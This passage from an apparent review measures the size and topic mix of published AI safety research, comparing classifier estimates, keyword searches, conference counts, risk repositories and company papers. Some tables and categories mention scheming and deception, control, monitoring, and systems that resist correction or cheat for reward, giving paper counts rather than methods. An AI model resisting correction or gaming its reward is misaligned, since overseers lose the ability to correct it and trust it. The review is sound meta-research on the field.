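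Papers wrongly classified as safety research can also make the field appear to grow. If the number of irrelevant papers doubles to 19,600 while the number of safety papers stays at 200, the classifier will count 356 safety papers instead of 258, a rise of 38%.

This matters for the figure of 45,000 papers. ETO also reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It is 76.3% for relevant papers and 82.5% when averaged over relevant and irrelevant papers, which implies 88.7% for irrelevant ones. If all the scores come from the same test papers, they are consistent only if about 31% of those papers were relevant. The model classified about 2% of the AI papers in the corpus as relevant.

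Out of 1,000 such test papers, about 309 would be relevant and 691 irrelevant. The model would correctly label 247 of the relevant papers and wrongly label 91, or 13%, of the irrelevant ones as relevant. That error rate can't apply to all of the roughly 2.2 million AI papers used for the estimate, because it would produce nearly 290,000 false positives, and the model labelled only 45,000 papers as relevant in total.

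This is probably because the test was unusually hard. Staff had chosen the papers because they might be relevant, so many of the irrelevant ones were near misses, whereas most AI papers are easy to reject. The error rate across the corpus has to be below about 2%, but even a rate of 0.5% would mean that about 11,000 of the 45,000 papers were wrongly included, and 1% would mean about 22,000, or nearly half.

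Researchers could largely settle how precise the model is by reading a random sample of the papers it labeled as AI safety. Licensing restrictions keep the full corpus from being public, but ETO has released its AI safety labels for use with OpenAlex, so others could draw such a sample.

### Did the American share really fall?

There are now three editions of these figures. The 2024 post covered 2017 to 2022, and the 2025 post covered 2018 to 2023. The latest edition, *AI safety* in ETO's online Research Almanac, covers 2019 to 2024. It gives counts and shares for each country but no overall total. The 11,829 American papers make up 21% of the field, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

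| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | roughly 56,000 (implied) |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| US share of top-cited papers | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese share of top-cited papers | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| US papers | about 12,000 (implied) | about 13,500 (implied) | 11,829 |

The top-cited papers are the 10% of each year's papers with the most citations. A paper with authors in two countries counts once for each country.

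On these figures, the American share of the field has almost halved in three editions. Yet neighbouring editions share five of their six years, and the first two differ in coverage only because the second drops 2017 and adds 2023. If the method stayed the same, 2023 had 15,000 more papers than 2017, and American papers made up only about 1,500 of the increase, or a tenth, although the United States had been producing 40% of the papers.

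Other leading producers did not take its place. China's share stayed at 12%, and Europe's slipped from 19% to 18%. Together the United States, China and Europe can account for at most about 5,700 of the additional 15,000 papers, which leaves at least 9,300. But in the latest edition India, Canada, Australia and Japan, the largest producers outside those three regions, have fewer than 6,000 papers between them over six years. Most of the 9,300 therefore probably had no country recorded. ETO includes such papers in the total but can't assign them to a country, so adding more of them lowers each country's recorded share even if its research output hasn't changed.

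In its 2025 post, ETO describes the American drop among top-cited papers as a couple of percentage points relative to European authors, and adds that it may not be meaningful. But the two published figures, 58% and 44%, are 14 points apart. ETO may have used older figures recalculated from newer data for its comparison, in which case the recalculation had already removed most of the fall.

There is firmer evidence that the measurement changed before the third edition. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for matching authors to organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations to the corpus and corrected others. Some countries' counts fell as a result. The same update removed Web of Science as a source, which shrank the corpus by about 7%, though ETO found the loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

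The drop in the American count is hard to explain without these changes. The count fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 when 2024 replaced 2018 in the period covered. But the latest edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the count should have risen.

Some of the decline in the American share seems to be real, but the fall from 40% to 21% can't be used to measure how quickly it is happening. Growth rates within one edition are a better guide than shares from different editions, because the same method applies to every year. In the latest edition, the number of American papers grew by 66%, German papers by 139%, Chinese papers by 365% and Indian papers by 1,481%. The other nine countries in the top ten all more than doubled their output.

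ETO warns that its data for the two most recent years may be materially incomplete, which would understate growth. The count also excludes papers with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so it misses part of China's output.

The familiar estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI research may also be out of date. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, or roughly 10% of AI research in English. That implies about 2 million AI papers in English, and 56,000 safety papers would be closer to 3% of that total than 2%. Over the same period, researchers published more than 130,000 papers on large language models, more than twice the implied number on safety.

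### Thirteen searches from 2020

Keyword searches avoid some of these difficulties, since anyone can see exactly which terms were searched. In *AI safety*, one of the first attempts, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) divided the field into topics and wrote 13 searches to cover them. In January 2020, they retrieved data on papers from 1985 to 2019 from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

They adjusted each search in Scopus until 90% of the sampled results were relevant, then ran the same searches in the other two databases. This percentage, which they call purity, is the same measure as precision, and it is well above the later classifier's 73.1%. But the searches probably had low recall. The search for adversarial robustness used a single phrase, "adversarial examples". The search for value alignment required the word "ethics", so it would miss purely technical papers on the subject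 that never used the word. They also dropped some topics, such as verification, because no search was precise enough. Their findings therefore depend partly on which topics have distinctive names.

Juric and colleagues included "existential risk" and "superintelligence" in their search for AI ethics papers, along with "machine ethics", "friendly AI" and "good AI", rather than searching for existential risk separately. Their chart shows the number of AI ethics papers rising steadily from 2003 and faster from 2010. Because the search combined these topics, readers can't tell whether the growth came from work on human extinction or from work on how machines should make moral choices.

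The paper gives no overall total. The set was evidently large, since the keyword "machine learning" occurs 3,052 times. Much of it was ordinary machine-learning research, with "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" among the most common keywords. The largest number of technical papers, 249, came from *Expert Systems with Applications*, while the leading journals for AI ethics had 32 each. The searches for explainable and interpretable AI probably brought in much of this ordinary research, because they covered all the fields of a record, not only the title, abstract and keywords, and so could pick up papers that mentioned the subject in passing.

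The study is still useful as history. Juric and colleagues found that activity increased markedly from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most growth. They found hardly any work on AI policy before 2018, but they searched for it using only the terms "AI policy" and "AI governance", so they may have missed work by legal scholars who wrote about regulating algorithms in different terms.

### Counting only papers that use the name

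Searching for the field by name gives a much smaller total. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and report 608 from 1995 to 20 June 2025.

For 2018 to 2023 they found 266 documents, while the larger estimate for the same years is 45,000, about 170 times as many. Scopus holds fewer preprints than a corpus that includes all of arXiv, but most of the difference must come from the search terms. A paper on bias in credit scoring or on defending image classifiers against malicious inputs counts as safety research under the broad definition, but may not contain either search phrase.

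The growth rates are similar, however. The annual number of documents that used the name rose from 19 in 2018 to 86 in 2023, an increase of 353%, compared with 312% in the broad estimate. Both series also jump in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. This agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. But the 353% figure is unstable because it starts from only 19 documents, and ten more in 2018 would have cut it to 197%. The number of documents that used the name reached 198 in 2024.

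A narrow search can also return unrelated documents. The 20 most-cited documents include a review of battery management for electric aircraft and a method for generating traffic scenarios. "Safe AI" can easily occur in a sentence about another kind of safety. The 608 documents also include 15 front-matter summaries of conference proceedings and a correction notice. Azmi and colleagues describe removing unrelated documents, but they give 608 as both the number retrieved for screening and the number analysed, so it is unclear what the screening removed.

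Counting only documents that use the name "AI safety" also changes which countries and institutions stand out. British institutions contributed to 19% of those documents, but to only 4% of papers in the latest broad count. This suggests that the label is more popular in Britain than elsewhere, or at least that British work on the wider list of topics is less prominent. Because only 608 documents use the name, a single author can affect the rankings. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote 25 of them, enough for Louisville to tie with Oxford as the most productive institution. Louisville is not among the ten leading organisations in the broad count, where Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646 papers.

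### Papers at leading conferences

A third approach is to pick a few important conferences and follow them over time. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, does this for "responsible AI", a category that covers privacy, fairness, transparency and security as well as safety. The team collected papers from six conferences by keyword. People checked papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a large language model checked the rest from their titles and abstracts.

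The six conferences accepted 329 responsible AI papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. The topic counts add up to more than 1,521 because a paper can belong to several topics.

Two of the conferences, AIES and FAccT, specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI, and more than half of their papers qualify. At the four general conferences, the share is about 8% and has stayed roughly flat since 2019, so the number of qualifying papers has grown mostly because the conferences have grown. This share is several times the estimate of 2% for AI research as a whole. Leading conferences may attract more of this work, but the definition used to count their papers is also wider in places than the ETO definition.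 It includes privacy, most of which the ETO definition leaves out, and its keywords include "fraud detection" and "causality".

Even counts limited to safety papers at leading conferences can differ widely, depending on what they include. Stanford HAI found 162 papers on security and safety in 2019, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers three of the six conferences, found nine safety papers that year. Stanford HAI's count includes any paper that has a keyword such as "adversarial attack" or "vulnerability assessment" and passes the later checks, and that kind of security research was already well established in 2019.

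National figures are volatile here too. The United States had 788 responsible AI papers in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while China went from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That lead could explain a gradual shift, but it does not easily explain why American output halved in a year when the total rose by 19%. It would be unwise to read much into the reversal without checking how the team recorded authors' affiliations in both years.

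### The main counts compared

The reviews and databases in the table also differ in whether they count all the papers found in a search or only those kept after screening. The 383 papers, for example, were kept after screening, while the 3,437 came straight from a search.

| Count | Source searched | What it counts | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, reference lists | Peer-reviewed journal articles on risks of AGI | To August 2020 | 16 |
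| Bareis and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science | Peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI | To September 2024 | 81 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Academic databases, references and citations | Papers mainly about AI that state a clear need for safety | Review published in 2025 | 383 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | Documents that use "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 |
| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex | Research on global catastrophic and existential risks of all kinds | To July 2024 | 3,437 found, 1,105 mapped |
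| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | AI safety papers | 2019 and 2026 | 9 and 954 |
| Stanford HAI | Six AI conferences | Responsible AI, including fairness and privacy | 2019–2025 | 5,949, of which 1,521 in 2025 |
| Juric and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | 13 topic searches, from explainability to reward hacking | 1985–2019 | None given |
| ETO, 2024 post | Merged corpus, English only | Broad definition of AI safety, applied by a classifier | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |
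| ETO, 2025 post | Same corpus | Same definition | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |
| ETO, latest edition | Same corpus without Web of Science | Same definition | 2019–2024 | Roughly 56,000 (implied) |

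## Which topics and dangers are heavily studied, and which are nearly absent?

Some reviewers have sorted published AI safety papers by topic, which suggests where research effort goes. Others have collected existing lists of AI risks and counted how often each danger appears, which indicates what people think could go wrong. The results differ because a danger can appear on most lists but in very few papers.

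### Topics at the main machine-learning conferences

In 2026 a team used a large language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, which covered misaligned systems and dangers from the most capable models. The other classes were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

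| Year | Classed as safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Most of this growth came from safety's share of accepted papers, which grew about 25-fold, while the conferences grew about 4.4-fold. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

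The 25-fold figure depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the share grew only about 12-fold. The 48 papers from 2022 are a steadier baseline, and from that year the share grew almost ninefold in four years. The biggest jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the share nearly tripled.

Some of the growth may also come from a change in the systems that researchers study. In the newer count, a 2019 paper on fooling an image classifier probably went under reliability, while a 2025 paper on fooling a chatbot into giving dangerous advice probably went under safety. Stanford HAI's wider category of responsible AI stayed at roughly 8% of papers at general conferences over much the same period, which is compatible with the growth if researchers have moved from older problems of reliability and fairness to problems with large language models.

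The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Topic | What the work involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
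| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could cause mass harm | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | Watching models for bad behaviour | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 45 | 2% |
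| Scheming and deception | Studying models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model could do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 | 0.3% |
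| Model organisms | Building deceptive or otherwise faulty models in order to study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biological risk | Preventing the use of AI to cause biological harm | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Asking whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 | 0.1% |

Interpretability and alignment training account for nearly half of the papers, and the six largest topics account for 89%. The five smallest topics have 27 papers in total. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring started with almost no papers.

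Some of the counts are low because most philosophers writing about AI welfare, and most policy researchers, would not submit to a machine-learning conference. The low count for control is harder to explain this way, because control is technical work that would suit these conferences. It may be low partly because each paper is assigned only one topic. A paper on detecting when an untrustworthy model misbehaves could count as control, monitoring or scheming, and a narrow topic like control will tend to lose such papers to broader ones.

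### Who writes these papers?

The team also searched the papers' full text for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. It retrieved about 2,300 papers, including 954 of the 999 from 2026, and confirmed a link in around 600. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link, compared with 150 of the 954 (16%) in 2026. Dedicated safety organisations are publishing more every year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth.

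The ranking of organisations depends on how the team credited papers. When each paper is credited only to the organisation that presumably led it, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, ranks first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The team credited companies with leading a paper only under fairly strict conditions, and it acknowledges that its looser rules for other organisations favoured Mila. The charitable funder acknowledged most often is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which appears in 120 papers, while the next appears in ten.

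The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. It acknowledges that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. It has published the model's reasoning for each paper so others can check it. The count leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and forum posts, where much safety work appears. It also doesn't measure how relevant each paper is to existential risk, because the team found that language models did poorly at rating this.

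### An earlier map, from 2022

Before ChatGPT was released, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its goal should be. Their review, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's map of science, which groups papers by their citations to one another.

They began with the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by checking a random sample of papers from each cluster. In each of those eight, at least 40% of the papers were relevant. Because they kept whole clusters, they could include papers that used none of the keywords, but they missed any safety paper in a cluster mainly about something else.

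| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, testing |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Explaining neural networks, extracting rules from them |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots learning from human demonstrations and feedback |

The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, compared with more than 1.9 million in all AI clusters, so safety made up less than 1% of AI research. One cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. For example, small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the subject's prestige had drawn people away from related problems.

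Adversarial robustness is also the largest topic in the conference count for those years, even though that count used a language model instead of citations. This agreement makes the early concentration on adversarial work more credible. But the conference count is much smaller, with only 31 safety papers for 2021, so it probably includes most of the adversarial work under reliability.

Toner and Acharya chose their three areas in advance, so their map could not show whether subjects such as deception or biological weapons had any literature. They came across one other cluster, of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, and judged about 41% of them relevant, or roughly 500. The cluster's most-cited work was *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book by Ray Kurzweil. The second was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned general worries about AI into technical problems.

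They were least sure about reward learning. Much of the work seemed to be about making robots more responsive to their users rather than about how hard it is to give an AI system the right goal. For one of the three clusters, they give the relevant share as 81% in one place and 56% in another.

### How often do lists of risks mention each danger?

*The AI risk repository* is a database of risks from published lists. Its team, mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched Scopus and seven preprint servers for records containing a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Including papers found through references, citations and experts, they collected 17,288 records.

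The reviewers labelled a random sample of the records, and software used the labels to put the most promising ones first. Under one of their stopping rules, they continued until 50 records in a row were irrelevant. They screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread. At that point, one of the four key papers they already knew about was still several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, which placed the paper among its first two records. The method can save a lot of work, but in this case relying on a single model would have missed an important paper.

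The original search, including references and expert suggestions, found 43 suitable documents, only 21 of them from databases. Later recommendations added 31 more. Nine of these were added in the latest version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which also added about 200 risks and brought the totals to 74 documents and 1,725 risks. Before March 2025, 22 of 44 recommended documents qualified, compared with nine of 78 afterwards. This could mean that few suitable lists are still missing, or just that people have become less selective in what they recommend.

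Each of the 1,725 risks is an entry in someone's list, so the same danger can appear many times. The team classified the entries in two ways. The first is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. For example, using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain is classified as human, intentional and after release. AI systems are the cause in 42% of the classified entries and humans in 38%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Intentional and unintentional harms each make up 35%. Only 13% of entries describe harm before release, while 62% describe harm after it.

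The other classification sorts entries by type of danger into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The team started from a 2022 scheme for language models by researchers at DeepMind, then revised it whenever too many entries did not fit. The most common topics among those entries included system failures, security weaknesses and races between developers.

| Danger | Share of documents | Share of entries |
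|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 41% | 4% |
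| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 34% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% |
| Toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| Devaluation of human work and culture | 32% | 2% |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 3% |
| Failure of governance | 27% | 4% |
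| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 21% | 1% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 16% | 1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 16% | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

The share of documents that cover a danger is a better measure of how widely people recognise it than the share of entries, which also depends on how finely each document divides the subject. For instance, only a third of the documents cover toxic content, but it is one of the two largest categories by entries because some documents divide it into many kinds.

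No document covers all 24 dangers. The median document covers eight, so someone who relies on a single list will probably miss most of them. Only two documents mention AI welfare. Five cover interactions between AI systems, and all five date from 2024 or 2025, which suggests that this danger was added recently.

The 74 documents behind these percentages are not all independent. Three come from overlapping teams at DeepMind, and one of those three was the starting point for the classification. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and its successor are counted as two documents. One person classified each entry, with discussion where needed, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the entries the same way.

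The inclusion criteria also affect which dangers look rare. After registering its protocol, the team decided to exclude documents that cover only one category of risk, so a detailed study of AI welfare would usually not qualify. The team's paper cites one such study, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, but does not count it among the 74. The 3% is the share of general lists that mention AI welfare and doesn't measure how much specialist work exists.

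### Often listed, seldom studied

The lists consist mostly of harms and the conference topics are mostly methods, so only some comparisons between them are possible. For example, the 657 papers on interpretability do not belong to any one danger, because interpretability might help people find deception, bias or ordinary mistakes.

The category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 60% of the lists, but only three conference papers are about biological risk. That category covers more than biological risk, and some relevant papers are probably classified under dangerous-capability evaluations or safeguards. But biological risk and dangerous-capability evaluations together make up only 2.5% of the safety papers.

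AI pursuing its own goals appears in about half of the lists. Whether researchers study it heavily depends on which papers count. Only 34 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, but another 457 are about training models to behave as intended, which is meant to prevent the problem. People who think current training methods will work on much more capable systems could reasonably count those papers as research on this danger, while people who expect capable systems to learn to fake good behaviour would count far fewer.

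Lack of transparency has the opposite pattern. It appears in only 30% of the lists, but interpretability is the largest conference topic. Discrimination appears in more lists than any other danger. It is missing from the conference topics only because fairness papers were put in another class.

Inequality, concentration of power and environmental harm each appear in at least 38% of the lists, but none has a conference topic of its own. Economists, lawyers and environmental scientists, who publish elsewhere, are more likely to study them. Only AI welfare and interactions between AI systems are rare in both counts.

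### What companies publish

Companies can study their own most advanced models, so their choice of topics matters. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes only technical work that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, and assigns each paper to one of 11 categories. Seven of these roughly match categories in the conference count.

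| Topic | Company papers | Conference safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including oversight methods | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | 298 (13%) |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |

The 621 conference papers combine alignment training and scalable oversight. The two distributions are fairly similar, except that companies published relatively more on evaluations, as expected, since they have to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

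Delaney and colleagues partly attributed the companies' priorities to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. They concluded that companies would probably not gain much more incentive to work on three small categories of research: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (systems that are safe by construction, for instance with formal proofs). They expected slow progress in these categories unless governments, charities or universities stepped in.

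There are still few papers on the first two at the conferences. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the conference count covers everyone's papers and includes years before the prediction was made.

A broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), found different gaps. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to help classify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with certain high-stakes subjects, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and false statements by models.

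Strauss and colleagues found papers on those subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed papers with different wording. Their result also applies only to the 11 institutions. Much of the research on AI in medicine, which ETO counts as a larger field than AI safety, presumably comes from hospitals and other universities.

Their result can be consistent with the Repository, where most listed risks arise after release, because work done before release is often meant to prevent harm afterwards. How much laboratory work can reveal is in dispute. Strauss and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt, the context and the software around it. Protections in a company's own chatbot may also be absent when another developer builds a product on the same model. If so, more testing before release will not replace the study of models in use. Independent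 researchers can't easily do that study, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong.

Comparisons of the share of each company's research that is about safety are less reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify titles from the three companies, and found that the share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But it compared 86 posts on Anthropic's blog and 59 on OpenAI's with 233 entries in Google DeepMind's index of papers. If a company starts posting more about its products, its measured share will fall even if it does as much safety research as before.

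### What laws and policies cover

The group behind the Repository has also applied its 24 categories to about 1,000 laws, bills and other governance documents collected by ETO. It used a language model to classify which dangers each document covers. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the least covered are AI welfare, interactions between AI systems, devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Security weaknesses, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency are among the most covered.

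Concentration of power and environmental harm are common on lists of risks but comparatively rare in these documents. This is not enough to conclude that governments everywhere ignore them, because the collection consists mostly of proposals from the United States, and the majority are federal, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. A general environmental law could also limit the harm from data centres without mentioning AI.

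The language model tends to overestimate coverage when a document uses governance-related language. It also ranked governance failure among the most covered dangers, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative considers this result unusable because the model did not apply the category accurately enough. The pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The low-coverage results may be somewhat more reliable than the high-coverage ones, since the known bias is towards overestimating.

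### When is an empty category a gap?

Sometimes a category looks empty because of a mistake. Faulty code led Delaney and colleagues to omit relevant papers from the first version of their review, and they had to publish a correction. With only 80 papers in total, a few omissions can have this effect.

The work may also have moved to another label. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field's research directions, found no separate landmark in reward modelling after 2017. The work continued as "reinforcement learning from human feedback", and the number of arXiv papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then it was a standard way to train models, and many people using it would not have described their work as safety research. A search for "reward modelling" would therefore wrongly suggest that the subject had died out.

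Multi-agent safety has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers specifically about multi-agent safety, but they note that DeepMind had published other research on how AI systems interact. Some of that research may be useful for safety even if that was not its purpose.

Other work is kept private. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Details of defences can also help attackers get around them. Interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but some robustness research is not. Biological risk is probably affected too, since a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would itself be dangerous. The three conference papers on biological risk are therefore poor evidence of how much research companies and governments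 are doing on it.

Some problems are still too unclear to write a paper about. Arb Research tried to include early work on such problems in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers blog posts as well as papers, but says it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Counts of published work will therefore tend to favour established subjects, whatever their importance.

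Even a real shortage of papers is a gap only if there should be more of them, which depends on how likely and severe the danger is and whether research would help. The Repository records none of this. Delaney and colleagues likewise warn against choosing what to fund from their counts alone, since an approach may be neglected because it isn't promising.

Of the subjects that look neglected, multi-agent safety has the strongest evidence of a real gap. It is scarce in company papers, conference papers, general lists of risks and governance documents, whose writers differ and have different reasons for leaving topics out. It is also technical enough for machine-learning conferences, and there is no obvious reason to keep most of it secret. The evidence of a gap is weaker for AI welfare, because conferences and general lists are poor places to look for philosophy. Finding out whether biological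 risk is neglected would require information from inside companies and governments.

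## Is the published literature mainly about existential risk?

Two reviews seem to give opposite answers, but both findings can be true because the two teams searched for different words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words associated with safety and read 383 papers on AI safety. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only "a very small fraction" of them dealt explicitly with extinction. Jehn and colleagues searched for words associated with catastrophe and mapped 1,105 documents on global catastrophic and existential risks of all kinds. They found more about AI than about any other danger.

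### A search built on safety words

In a review published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined which risks researchers address at each stage of an AI system's life and which remedies they propose. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, finishing on 1 November 2023. A record had to match all three layers of the search in its title, abstract or keywords.

| Layer | Terms, any one of which was enough |
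|---|---|
| AI | "AI", "AGI", "frontier AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "reinforcement learning" and similar names |
| Safety | "safe\*", "robust\*", "align\*" |
| Stage of life | Words for design (such as "model\*" or "system"), deployment ("data\*", "train\*"), operation ("interact\*", "online") or decommissioning ("remov\*", "delet\*") |

The third layer excludes little, because almost every machine-learning abstract mentions a model, a system, data or training. The selection therefore depends mostly on the three safety stems, of which "robust\*" is probably the broadest. Statisticians and engineers call a method robust if it copes with imperfect data or changing conditions, whether or not a failure would endanger anyone.

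The search as described looks too broad to have returned only 2,666 papers. Schoeberl and colleagues found about 2.5 million AI publications by keyword in a larger corpus. If Scopus held a million of them, and one in 50 used a word beginning with "robust", this search would have returned 20,000 papers. The reviewers probably applied another limit that they didn't report, which could also have affected which risks look common.

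Following references and citations also brought in some preprints that the databases lacked. Of the rules that cut the set to 383 papers, the most relevant here excluded papers that state no clear need for safe AI. It should have removed papers that use the word "robust" but have nothing to do with safety, though it is hard to tell how strictly the reviewers applied it. Their map of terms from the selected papers has a cluster about people and society, one about safe reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), one about adversarial attacks and one about classifying data. The last includes support vector machines and random forests, older techniques that few people associate with dangerous AI.

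The map also includes "food safety", "smart grid" and "pharmacovigilance", each of which had to occur at least ten times to appear. This is surprising, because another rule excluded work tied to one application. Either the reviewers applied that rule loosely or the map includes papers they later rejected.

### The eight types of risk

To sort the papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built on an earlier scheme from DeepMind and arrived at eight types of risk.

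| Type of risk | What goes wrong | Papers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data mislead the system | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't see how the system works or whether it breaks rules | 72 | 15.2% |
| System misspecification | Developers get the requirements or the design wrong | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | The system's goals differ from what people want | 57 | 12.0% |
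| Unsafe exploration | The system does damage while learning by trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Someone supplies malicious inputs or training data | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | The system resists correction, modifies itself or cheats to get its reward | 20 | 4.2% |

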